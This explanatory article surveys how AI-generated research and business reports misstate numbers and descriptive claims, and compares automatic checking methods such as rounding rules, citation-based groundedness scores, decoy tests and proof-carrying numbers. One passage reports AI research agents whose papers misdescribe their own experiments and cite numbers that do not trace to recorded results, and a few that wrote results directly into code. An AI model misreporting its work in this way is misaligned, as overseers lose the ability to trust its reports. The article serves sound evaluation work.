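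Shao and colleagues confirmed that a large collection of training text has this skew. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers together contained every digit equally often. The models still produced small digits more often than large ones. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in Mistral-7B's answers, instead of the expected 10%. When an answer was wrong, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small. In a simpler test, a model asked to identify the last number in a list ending 2.95, 1.81, 8.26 chose 1.81.

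Disabling a few of the internal units that favoured particular digits corrected some of the wrong answers. This is good evidence that the bias causes errors, at least in small models doing arithmetic. It doesn't show how much the bias matters in the much larger models that now write research reports. The bias also can't explain misattribution, where a real number is attached to the wrong thing.

A model may even replace a number in the text it was given. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) mentions an experiment in which researchers altered a drug dose in the text and the model sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. The paper also gives a hypothetical example in which a model reports growth in the Philippine economy as 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. Even a careful reader can't be sure this is an error, because 5.7% rounds to 6%. Reporting "6.0%" would clearly be an error,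 because it implies precision to a tenth of a percentage point.

Careful reading often misses errors when the reader doesn't check a source. Iwamoto and colleagues planted errors in news articles by changing names, numbers and other words, then asked language models to find them from the text alone. GPT-5.4 scored only 52% on a measure that combines precision and recall. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewing a model's answers to scholarly questions rarely noticed plausible but invented details in its references. One caught an error only because it was in their own name.

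A language model acting as a judge can accept wrong numbers even when it has the correct ones. Tambi and colleagues gave a model the correct figures for their Treasury questions, and it still accepted 32 wrong answers, most of them off by a single digit. For the actual scoring, they used a short program that accepts only answers within a narrow range around the correct value.

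## How is a number checked automatically?

A program that checks a number has to find a value to compare it with and then decide whether the two agree. Requiring identical digits would reject many correct claims, because reports contain rounded, abbreviated and converted figures. Finding the right value is harder than judging agreement, because a false number often exactly matches a different value in the records.

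### When do two numbers agree?

The simplest check is *value matching*, which accepts a number if the same value appears anywhere in the source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use a version that takes its precision from the way the report writes the number. If the report gives a value *v* to *d* decimal places, a source value *u* matches when

*v* − ½ × 10⁻ᵈ ≤ *u* ≤ *v* + ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

A growth rate written as 5.1% matches any source value from 5.05% to 5.15%, but one written as 5.10% matches only values from 5.095% to 5.105%. For percentages, the program also checks the source value multiplied by 100, so 8.04% matches 0.0804 in a results file.

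Other checkers allow a fixed percentage of error. When Haque and colleagues had a language model verify reports by professional analysts, it applied a tolerance of 1%. One analyst had written that Johnson & Johnson acquired Momenta Pharmaceuticals for $6 billion, but the press release gives $6.5 billion. The model rejected the claim because a 1% tolerance allows an error of only $65 million. The claim would pass under the rounding rule, since rounding to whole billions allows an error of up to $500 million, exactly the difference here.

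A value halfway between two rounded numbers can pass or fail depending on the rounding rule. The rule above accepts both 6 and 7 for $6.5 billion because it is equally far from each. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank proposal for displaying official statistics, instead rounds both the displayed value and the official value and accepts the number if the results are equal. By the convention taught in schools, 6.5 rounds up to 7, so "$6 billion" fails. Some programming languages, including Python, round a half to the nearest even number, which is 6, so "$6 billion" passes. Two programs could therefore apply the same written rule to the Momenta claim and return opposite results.

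Rounding both values can also be too lenient. If the rule rounds to whole numbers, it accepts growth of 6.4% when the official figure is 5.7%, because both become 6. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' rule would reject 6.4%, because it requires a number written to one decimal place to be correct to one decimal place.

Here is how their rule compares with a 1% tolerance on the Momenta claim, three invented ones and another from the analysts' reports, about the 2023 operating income of CVS, a US pharmacy company:

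| Reported | Source | Rounding to the precision written | 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $6.5 billion | Accept | Reject |
| $415 million | $412 million | Reject | Accept |
| The year 2024 | The year 2025 | Reject | Accept |
| 1,500 suppliers | 1,507 suppliers | Reject if the zeros are exact, accept if they are rounding | Accept |
| $14,599 million (CVS) | $13,743 million | Reject | Reject |

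A percentage tolerance does not work for dates, because 1% of 2025 is about 20 and every year from 2005 to 2045 would pass. It would also accept the misread digit in the Treasury accounts, an error of $2,000 in $6.7 billion. The rounding rule is ambiguous for numbers with trailing zeros, because "1,500" could be an exact count or an estimate. Neither rule can determine whether the CVS figure is a mistake or follows a different definition of operating income.

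The model marked 4.7% of the claims in one firm's reports as errors. Haque and colleagues checked some of these and found that the cause was generally rounding or conflicting evidence, so the tolerance probably caused some false alarms.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers* lets each application set its own rules, and the publisher of the data can also issue standard ones. A drug dose might need an exact match, and a growth rate might need to be right to one decimal place. A looser tolerance applies only when the sentence contains a word such as "about" or "roughly". This seems the best arrangement because it distinguishes writers who say a figure is approximate from those who don't, though somebody has to set the rule for each kind of figure.

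### Units and scale

Two different numbers can also express the same quantity in different units. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give the example of the claim "Water boils at 100C" and a document that gives the boiling point as 212F. A version of MiniCheck with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rejected the claim. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a verifier with one billion parameters to write out its reasoning, and it accepted the claim.

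The smaller model first equated 100°C with 100°F, but then converted the temperature correctly and reached the right verdict. It did badly on claims drawn from mathematical word problems, where 43.2% of its errors were in arithmetic. For instance, it rejected the true claim that a woman makes $18 a day at a farmers' market, although the document contained the figures needed to calculate this. Rao and Callison-Burch report that a specialised seven-billion-parameter verifier also performed close to chance on such claims.

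These are small models, and the temperature case is a single example, so neither result is much evidence about the large models of late 2026. The results still matter to anyone who uses a small verifier to save money on reports with hundreds of claims.

Ordinary code converts 100°C to 212°F without error (100 × 1.8 + 32 = 212). But the code needs the units, which often aren't next to the number. If Harlow's accounts give its revenue as "412,000" in thousands of dollars, a program that reads only the digits will accept the false claim that Harlow's revenue was $412,000 and reject the true claim that it was $412 million.

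### Why finding the value proves little

Even with perfect handling of rounding and units, value matching is a poor test of whether a number is right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried it on numbers that their annotators had labelled in papers by AI research agents. Excluding settings and extraction mistakes, the annotators could trace 158 of the 211 numbers to the right result. Value matching accepted all 158, but it also accepted 50 of the 53 that lacked proper support. In the two test samples, it accepted 87% and 95% of the numbers without proper support.

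Value matching therefore had a precision of 76%, barely above the 75% of all numbers that were traceable. It fails because most of the unsupported numbers were misattributed, and misattributed numbers do appear somewhere in the records. The agents' files are also so large that an invented number may match something by chance. A match in a two-page press release would be stronger evidence, although a press release also prints last year's figure beside this year's, so a misattributed number could still match.

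### Searching outwards from the citation

One improvement is to give more credit for a match near the place where the report cites its source. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, describe a scoring program that does this. Nomad itself is an AI system that explores a collection of documents and writes reports on what it finds. The scoring program takes each sentence, table row or list item, extracts the numbers and converts them to a standard form, so that "$1.5M" becomes 1,500,000. It then looks for each number in the sources cited in the same sentence, and if it finds nothing, it widens the search step by step:

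| Where the program finds the number | Score if the sentence has a citation | Score if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence | 1.0 | – |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Only in the text of an earlier section | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only in the agent's record of its research | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nowhere, and the cited pages won't open | 0.1 | – |
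| Nowhere, for any other reason | 0 | 0 |

A report's *numeric groundedness* is the average score of its numbers. If a report contains five numbers that score 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, its groundedness is 3.2 ÷ 5, or 0.64.

The low scores for numbers with the wrong citation make sense, because a reader who follows the citation won't find the number. But they also let a writer raise the score by leaving out a doubtful citation. A number that appears in another source cited in the same section scores 0.4 with the wrong citation and 0.8 with none.

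Repetition can also raise the score of a false number. An invented figure scores 0 where it first appears, but if the report repeats it in three later sections, the program finds it in the earlier text each time and gives it 0.5. The four mentions then average 0.375, although none of them has a source.

The score also can't detect a number that is attached to the wrong thing. Jia and colleagues give the example of a claim that revenue grew 15%, cited to a page where 15% is the growth in users. The number still gets the full score of 1.0, so they have a language model separately judge whether the source supports each claim.

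Jia and colleagues scored 35 reports from each of three systems in four settings. OpenAI's research agent, o3-deep-research, beat Nomad in three of the four settings, scoring between 65 and 78 out of 100, while Nomad scored between 60 and 68. But when they counted how many of the numbers in the reports were grounded, the share was 76% to 84% for Nomad and 22% to 33% for OpenAI's agent.

The weights in the table can't explain that reversal by themselves. If a third of the numbers scored 1.0 and the rest scored 0.5, the average would be about 0.67, well below OpenAI's best result of 0.78. Perhaps the published score gives every report the same weight, while the count pools all the numbers. A few reports full of ungrounded numbers would then lower the share much more than the score. A reader who saw only one of the two measures could easily pick the wrong system.

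### Does the number belong to this result?

Programs were checking numbers in scientific papers before language models were used to write them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention two forerunners from psychology. *statcheck* recalculates p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) from the other statistics in the paper. When applied to about 250,000 p-values, it found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers they came from. *GRIM* tests whether a reported average is possible. If 28 people each give a whole-number rating, their average can't be 5.19, because a total of 145 gives 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21.

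Both tools need only the paper, which makes them easy to use. But a number from the wrong experiment can be possible and consistent with the rest of the paper. A checker needs the records behind the paper to catch this error.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had those records, and they built a program that tests whether a number belongs to the result that the sentence describes. It contains no language model, so it returns the same verdict each time. It works in six steps:

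1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, along with the words around it. For a number in a table, these are the row label, the column heading and the caption.
2. It collects the values in the agent's result files, along with the words that identify them, such as headings, labels and file names. It ignores the agent's own prose and code, because a number in a draft is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
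3. It finds the values that match the number under the rounding rule, and discards those from bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers.
4. It scores how well the words around each matching value fit the words around the number in the paper.
5. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, or *decoys*, to see how easily a wrong number would score as well.
6. It returns a verdict.

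The score in step 4 measures the overlap between two sets of words. If the number in the paper has *n* content words around it, *m* of them also appear around the value in the file, and the two sets contain *t* different words in total, the score is

*s* = *m* / √(*n* × *t*)

Suppose the sentence has eight content words and the label in the file has five, three of which also occur in the sentence. Together they contain ten different words, so the score is 3 / √(8 × 10), or 0.34. A 40-word log line that shares four words with the sentence scores 4 / √(8 × 44), or 0.21. The formula favours short, specific labels over long ones that overlap with many sentences. The program keeps the highest score among the matching values.

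A high score can still be a coincidence if the files contain many similar results with similar labels. The decoys guard against this. The program makes them by changing the last decimal place of the number by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in each direction, so the decoys for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It gives each decoy the same surrounding words as the real number, finds its best score and calculates

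*p* = (1 + the number of decoys that score at least as high as the real number) / 11

If no decoy does as well as the real number, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09. If even one does, *p* is at least 2/11, or about 0.18. The strict setting requires *p* to be at most 0.1, so the real number has to beat all ten decoys.

The program gives each number one of three verdicts. A number is *certified* if its context score is at least 0.12 and it beats every decoy. It is *untraced* if no value outside the bulk data matches it. Otherwise it is *unattributed*, which means the value is in the files but the program can't tie it to the right result.

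Alfaqeeh and colleagues illustrate the method with two numbers from the agents' papers:

| | 0.8749 | 0.1000 |
|---|---|---|
| What the paper describes | An entropy, measured in bits | The result of an encoder, a component of a model |
| Matching values in the files | 2 | 24 |
| Best match | 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" | A setting used in training |
| Context score | 0.38, higher than any decoy | 0.11, below the threshold |
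| Verdict | Certified | Unattributed |
| Human label | Traceable | Wrong source |

Value matching would have accepted both numbers. The context score separates them, but 0.1000 missed the threshold by only 0.01, so the example illustrates the method better than it supports it.

### How well the program works

The labelled numbers provide that evidence. They also show what each part of the program contributes. The last column below gives the share of deliberately altered numbers that each version accepts:

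| Version of the check | Traceable numbers accepted, of 158 | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 | Altered numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
| The value appears outside bulk data | 158 | 48 | 71.7% |
| It also passes the context score | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| It passes the decoy test, with no minimum score | 104 | 16 | 3.8% |
| It passes both tests | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

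The full program certified 85 numbers, and the annotators could trace 78 of them, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the strict setting before they labelled any numbers, so they could not have tuned it to the labels. But during the labelling they corrected one fault in the program, which had been treating rendered copies of the papers as result files, so a number in a paper could match itself.

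Most of the improvement over value matching comes from the context score. Adding the decoy test removes only one more unsupported number, but it also removes 17 traceable ones. The decoys are useful for catching numbers that nobody ever computed. Without them, the program would certify nearly a fifth of the altered values. If misattribution is the only concern, the context score alone may be better.

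The program's weakness is that it misses many traceable numbers. It certified 49% of those in the sample, but the sample overrepresented certified numbers. Correcting for this by reweighting lowers the figure to 35%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the program had failed to certify. In 13 cases, the right value scored higher than every decoy, but still too low to be certified, typically because the sentence listed several numbers and the words about the others reduced the overlap. In six, decoys matched equally well. In the remaining 18, another value scored higher, most often one from a log or with a generic label. Clear labels and sentences with fewer numbers would therefore make papers easier to check.

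The researchers tried replacing the word overlap with a measure of similarity in meaning, computed by a small language model, but this didn't help. On 129 numbers not used for tuning, the new version certified 21 at its best setting, compared with 57 for the original. Labels in result files are often strings such as "rel_l2_std", where only the last three letters distinguish a standard deviation from an average.

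The program also ignores many of the numbers that matter in a business report. It skips whole numbers because most whole numbers in research papers are counts, list positions or years. It skips numbers with one significant digit because they match too many values. It would check none of Harlow's three numeric claims: revenue of $412 million, growth of 8% and 2,300 employees.

Comparing agents by their share of certified numbers is also risky. Across 99 papers, the program certified an average of 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. For one of those seven, based on Claude Opus 5.5, 99% of the values appeared somewhere in its files, but the program certified only 14%.

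Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the OpenAI agents' numbers are easier to trace, and that the gap doesn't come from files that the program reads more easily. They note that the program certified 50% of the traceable numbers from one OpenAI agent in the labelled sample and 49% of those from all the other agents. But they drew about 40% of that sample from certified numbers, whatever an agent's overall rate, which pushes the two percentages together. If the program certifies 63% of all an agent's numbers, nearly all of them correctly, it must certify more than half of that agent's traceable numbers. Part of the gap may therefore come from clearer labels in the files.

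### Adding a language model

A language model can recognise a result even when the label uses different words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the text around each number and the three best-matching values from the files. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, almost twice the program's share. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted 7. All 19 were misattributions, which this kind of check is meant to catch.

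The comparison on the 129 numbers not used for tuning shows what happens when the two methods work together:

| | Numbers accepted | Traceable, of 94 | Unsupported, of 35 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 57 | 51 | 6 | 89% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 11 | 89% |
| Both accept | 52 | 51 | 1 | 98% |

The model has a false acceptance rate of 31%, compared with 17% for the program. Their precision is the same only because the model also accepts many more of the genuine numbers.

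Requiring both the program and the model to accept a number works well because they make different mistakes. The program compares words without understanding them, while the model understands them but is too lenient. The model agreed with all 51 of the program's correct certifications and rejected five of its six wrong ones. The sample is small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined precision runs from 90% to 100%. The two checks also aren't fully independent, since the model saw only the values that the program had selected.

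The model is also useful for the numbers that the program can't certify. It accepted 50 of these, and 40 were traceable. A precision of 80% is too low for a final verdict, but it can help a human reviewer decide what to look at first. An editor could let through the numbers that both methods accept and start the manual review with those that both reject.

The program's rejection of a number is by itself weak evidence of an error, because annotators could trace 80 of the 126 labelled numbers that it left uncertified. So without a correction for these misses, the share of certified numbers greatly understates the share that are sound.

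### Recording the source in advance

All these checks try to work out where a number came from after the text is written. The alternative is to make the model name its source for each number as it writes. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers*, the model receives a set of official records, each with an identifier, an indicator, a country or other entity, a period, a value and a unit. One record might give the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%. When the model uses the figure, it attaches the record's identifier, and the program that displays the text compares the number with that one record.

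The display program marks a number as verified if it agrees with its record under the chosen rule, adds a warning if it disagrees, and leaves it unmarked if it has no identifier. Only the display program can add the verified mark, so the model can't fake it by writing a tick or the word "verified". An unmarked number may still be correct, because the model may have left out the identifier. If the model often does this, most of the text will remain unverified.

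This method avoids accidental matches because the program looks at one record rather than thousands of values. It doesn't fully prevent misattribution, because the rules check the number against the record's value but don't check the rest of the sentence against the record's entity and period. If the model attached the 2024 record to the sentence "The Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2023", the program would still mark the number. A reader could discover the mistake by opening the details behind the mark, and a stricter program could prevent it by inserting the country and year from the record along with the value.

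## How do descriptive claims go wrong?

A descriptive claim has no value to miscopy, so its errors are in the words. The writer has usually found a relevant source, but the source supports something weaker or narrower than the claim. Four sentences about Harlow Tools, the invented company, show the typical errors:

| Kind | In the source | In the generated report | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
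| Status | Harlow held ISO 9001 certification until March 2025 | Harlow holds ISO 9001 certification | The certification lapsed |
| Compliance | Harlow met its bank's limit on debt in 2025 | Harlow complies with the conditions of its bank loan | One condition became all of them |
| Risk | Losing its largest customer could force Harlow to close a factory | Losing its largest customer will force Harlow to close a factory | "Could" became "will" |
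| Relation | Harlow's sales rose after it opened a web shop | The web shop raised Harlow's sales | A sequence became a cause |

### Status

A claim about something's status, such as whether a law is in force, can become false when that status changes, even if nobody misread the source. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Thai law, includes an audit of 156,650 court decisions. Half of them cite law that has since changed, as do two in three of the Supreme Court decisions. A model could summarise such a decision accurately and still give the reader a rule that no longer applies.

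Searching only current law would miss repealed provisions, which an older case may depend on. In the benchmark, models lost about three times as many points for missing a repealed provision as for reading an amended one.

Clinical trials also change status. Huang and colleagues describe a report on HIV prevention that said the PILLAR trial had found in 2024 that 75% of US participants preferred an injected drug to daily pills. A specialist rejected the claim because the trial was due to run until December 2025 and the cited press release doesn't mention PILLAR. The second reason is stronger, since researchers can publish interim results before a trial ends.

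### Compliance

The word "complies" means little without a rule, and often a date and a place as well. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of how language models check whether documents are current, has them consider whether each cited clause was in force on the relevant date, belongs to the right jurisdiction and applies to the facts. A claim of compliance can fail on any of these points even if it quotes the clause correctly.

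Choosing the wrong standard is an easy mistake. *Standard Applicability Judgment and Cross-jurisdictional Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that matches medical devices with applicable standards. It matched a wearable thermometer with a general safety standard but missed a more specific one, whose text doesn't contain words like "wearable" or "Bluetooth". A writer who relied on that match could truthfully say the thermometer meets a safety standard without knowing whether it meets the one that matters most.

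A compliance check can also have more than two outcomes. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a language model checked loan applications against a lender's rules and returned 396 verdicts: 290 compliant, 41 policy exceptions, 38 non-compliant, 25 with missing information and 2 for manual review. A policy exception is, roughly, a departure from a rule that the lender can choose to allow.

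These applications had 13 known exceptions, and the model marked 11 of them. In one of the two misses, it recognised the exception but marked the application as compliant with the rule, because the application had disclosed the exception. Disclosing an exception isn't the same as following the rule, but the two are easy to confuse in a short summary.

### Risk

Writers express risk and doubt with hedges such as "may" and "possibly". If a model drops the hedge, the claim can be wrong even though every remaining word comes from the source. In one radiology report, a doctor wrote that extra space behind a patient's breastbone was possibly due to COPD, a chronic lung disease. A small model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the sentence to say that the space was due to COPD.

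*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, measured how often such changes occur. Five language models reworded 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original.

Simple paraphrasing changed the certainty expressed in 37.5% to 64.0% of the scientific sentences and 24.3% to 38.3% of the medical ones, depending on the model. When the models rewrote the scientific findings as news, the share reached 75.3%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but on the medical sentences Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it.

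Larger models also changed the certainty of findings, though not always in the same direction. When GPT-5.4 rewrote findings as news, it changed the certainty of 46.1% of them but raised it in only 15.1%, so it made findings sound less certain about twice as often as more certain.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical text repeatedly, the share of sentences whose certainty it had raised grew from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. This could matter for a research agent that summarises a page, condenses its notes and then drafts a report from them.

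These agents' work is closer to summarising than to rewording single sentences. When the five models summarised academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the findings that appeared in both the abstract and the summary. They increased certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it.

These rates are approximate because people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. In a test of the single-sentence measure, 129 annotators had an agreement score of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge model matched their consensus better than the average annotator did. Belem and colleagues have not tested the measure for summaries as thoroughly.

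A claim can repeat a number correctly but drop the source's hedge. *SemanticCite* (2025), which describes a tool for checking citations, gives the example "Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in cardiovascular disease risk". The source reports a reduction of "up to 50% in some studies" and adds that results vary. A program that only checked whether the number appeared in the source would accept the claim.

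### Relations

A claim about a relation can get its direction wrong or turn an association into a cause. For instance, *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in the abstracts of machine-learning papers became 22.8% less common after language models came into use. The timing is consistent with language models removing the hedges but doesn't prove that they did, so the claim "language models removed 22.8% of the hedges" would be unsupported even though the number is right.

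Huang and colleagues found a similar error in a report on language learning. The cited study found a strong correlation (0.798) between students' emotions about achievement and their emotional engagement. The report gave the correct figure but presented it as the correlation for positive emotions such as hope, and added that negative emotions "reduced participation". The study had not separated positive emotions from negative ones, and a correlation alone could not have shown that either kind reduced participation.

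Reversals are easier to recognise if the reader knows the subject. One language model described *NYSRPA v. Bruen* as a setback for supporters of gun rights. The ruling favoured them, because the US Supreme Court struck down a New York restriction on carrying guns.

Claims about how court cases relate can also be wrong to different degrees. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) asked models to read court opinions and name the earlier decisions that each one overruled. The models sometimes named only one of several overruled decisions, chose a case that the opinion merely mentioned, or invented one. Invented cases are the easiest of these errors to catch, because a search for them finds nothing. Courts have sanctioned lawyers both for citing cases that don't exist and for citing real ones that don't support the argument, as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes.

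Models can also exaggerate how closely two things resemble each other. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), models compared research questions with earlier papers. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match. In a larger set of 138 such errors, the model still acknowledged that the question was open in 58% to 90% of cases, depending on the system, so its overall answer could be right even when it misdescribed a paper.

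### "Double-double" and "led"

Some descriptive words have precise definitions, while others have vague boundaries. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, found errors in both kinds when annotators checked 60 basketball reports that three neural networks had written from game statistics. The annotators marked 474 wrong numbers, 317 wrong names and 334 wrong words. These systems are much older than today's language models, so the counts are out of date, but the distinction is still useful.

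A player has a *double-double* with ten or more in exactly two of five statistics: points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks. Ten or more in three is a triple-double. The systems misused "double-double" 23 times despite this simple rule, and misused "led", which has no such rule, 40 times.

Suppose one player has 25 points but no rebounds or assists, and a teammate has 22 points, ten rebounds and ten assists. The teammate clearly has a triple-double, but it is less clear who led the team, because the first player scored more and the second arguably played better.

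Vague words can still be clearly wrong. For most of the errors with "led", all the annotators agreed that the word didn't fit. In one example text, Marc Gasol leads the Memphis Grizzlies with 18 points, although his teammate Mike Conley scored 24.

The two kinds of word need different checks. A program with the game's statistics can test "double-double" by counting, just as it would test a numeric claim, but somebody has to choose a measure before it can test "led". Business reports also mix the two kinds. A loan contract defines when a company is "in default", but "financially strong" has no set definition.

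When there is no agreed way to measure a descriptive claim, the fairest verdict may be that nobody can tell whether it is true. Huang and colleagues cite a report that called reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, the "most promising" approach to scheduling construction projects in changing conditions. Recent reviews call it promising, but few studies compare it directly with the alternatives, so a specialist marked the claim inconclusive rather than false.

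### True sentences that mislead

Thomson and Reiter's annotators also found 51 *context errors*, in which a statement is literally true but leads the reader to a false conclusion. All but one involved players. In the same example text, the sentence about Gasol is followed by "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the opposing team, the Phoenix Suns. After a sentence about the Grizzlies, "added" implies that he played for them.

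Checking atomic claims one at a time can miss this kind of error. An extractor would probably reduce the sentence to "Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points", which is true but omits the misleading connection. None of the automatic checkers in Thomson and Reiter's competition detected context errors.

A system can get better at numbers while getting worse at context. The newest of the three systems made the fewest number errors, 5.5 per report compared with 7.9 and 10.4, but the most context errors, 1.7 compared with 0.6 and 0.3.

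The same thing could happen in a report on Harlow: "Harlow's auditor resigned in May. In June, the company announced a loss." Both sentences could be true even if the auditor resigned because of poor health.

### Papers that misdescribe the work

AI research agents misdescribe their methods as well as misattributing their numbers. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed, a language-model judge had assessed each agent's paper against a list of integrity criteria. Some groups of criteria failed far more often than others:

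| What the criteria check | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| The reported numbers trace back to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it had set out in advance | 27% |
| The agent ran what the paper says it ran | 26% |
| The agent did not write results directly into the code | 1% |

In the typical failure, a paper described something close to what the agent had done. One paper described an "identical schedule" for every condition, but the records showed different schedules. Another described a model term that the final simulation never applied.

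The top two rows are not error rates for descriptive and numeric claims, because the first group contains some numeric mismatches, such as a misreported number of training rounds, and because a criterion is not a single claim. The judge applied only about 2.4 criteria on number traceability to each paper, while the average paper contained about 147 numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program could check.

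The rates also depend heavily on the agent. The agent based on OpenAI's Astra failed none of the criteria on matching the code, but six of the other eight agents failed 56% to 84% of them. The judge was also an Astra model, so its ratings may have been biased. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 reassess 30 papers, it also rated those by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest. But it passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while the original judge passed 6, so a different judge might have produced a figure well below 52%.

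### Errors at each stage of research

Huang and colleagues list 22 types of error in AI-written research reports and sort them by stage: six arise in collecting evidence, nine in analysing it and seven in generalising from it. One of the 22 covers misstated figures, and a few others can involve numbers. These types are more typical of descriptive claims:

| Stage | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
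| Collecting | Out-of-date source | Citing a 2019 draft after a 2024 version reversed its conclusion |
| Collecting | Mismatched context | Supporting a claim about law with results from biomedicine |
| Analysing | Unsupported cause | Claiming that a method reduces errors when the data show only an association |
| Analysing | Blended studies | Ranking two methods that no study has compared directly |
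| Generalising | Dropped condition | Leaving out "in low-resource settings" |
| Generalising | Exaggeration | Writing "always improves performance" after limited tests |
| Generalising | Certainty from one study | Applying a laboratory result to an entire industry |

Knowing the stage at which an error arose helps in fixing it, because a better search can replace an out-of-date source but won't restore a condition that the writer left out. Another type on the list, omitted counter-evidence, may not be visible in any single sentence. For example, a report can have a source for everything it says but cite a small favourable trial and ignore a larger unfavourable one.

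Huang and colleagues tested their specialists by planting errors of these types in real sentences. One sentence said that a study of 245 users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, found perseverance was among the factors linked to better listening scores. The altered version made perseverance the "primary factor". The names and numbers stayed the same, so only someone who compared the wording with the study would notice the error.

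Excluding the planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. The rate for whole reports is probably lower, because Huang and colleagues deliberately favoured important claims and claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

### From one study to everyone

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three changes: from a specific group to a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation. In a set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a conclusion of one of these broader kinds. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained them more often:

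| Model | Asked simply to summarise | Also asked not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Subtracting the original 20% gives an overgeneralisation rate of 26% to 73% for the first three models. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Across three models, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high as when experts summarised the same medical articles for doctors.

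One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the 26 weeks and the placebo comparison, and the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote doesn't mention safety.

A change of tense can hide a change from association to cause. Another study found that women with a history of gestational diabetes had a lower risk of type 2 diabetes for each additional healthy factor, but ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

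Some changes are less serious. One summary by DeepSeek changed a finding that obesity surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers to "is associated", but kept the patient group and the comparison. Few readers would draw a different conclusion from the new wording. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, so their rates measure departures from the original text rather than false statements. They also tested only models from early 2025 or before.

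Attempts to prevent these changes have had mixed results. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. Belem and colleagues reduced the share of distorted news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9% by adding three instructions, including one to preserve certainty.

The studies also found different effects of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. With temperature set to zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. Both findings could be right, since scope and certainty are different properties and the studies used different models.

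### Partly supported claims

Outright contradictions may be rare when a model has the right source in front of it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models relevant sections of guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and had them answer 222 questions with an exact quote for every claim. A language model then judged how well the quotes supported the claims. In a test on 70 cases, it agreed closely with two human annotators. Adding up the results for all 14 models gives 7,049 claims with a genuine quote:

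| Support from the quotes | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 3,902 | 55% |
| Partial | 3,027 | 43% |
| None | 118 | 2% |
| Contradiction | 2 | Less than 0.1% |

Most of the claims without full support added a detail that wasn't in the quote. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quote covered only the aspirin and the dose. The added detail can be numeric, as it is here, so this group isn't purely descriptive. In 293 claims, the model strengthened a recommendation, for example by changing "should" to "must". In 115 it widened the group of patients, and in 12 it turned an association into a cause.

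When a claim included an extra detail, the model had usually quoted too little. When a language model searched the guideline sections again, it found the missing evidence for 2,453 of the 2,725 claims with this problem. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same search for exaggerated claims, so some of those may also have support elsewhere in the guidelines.

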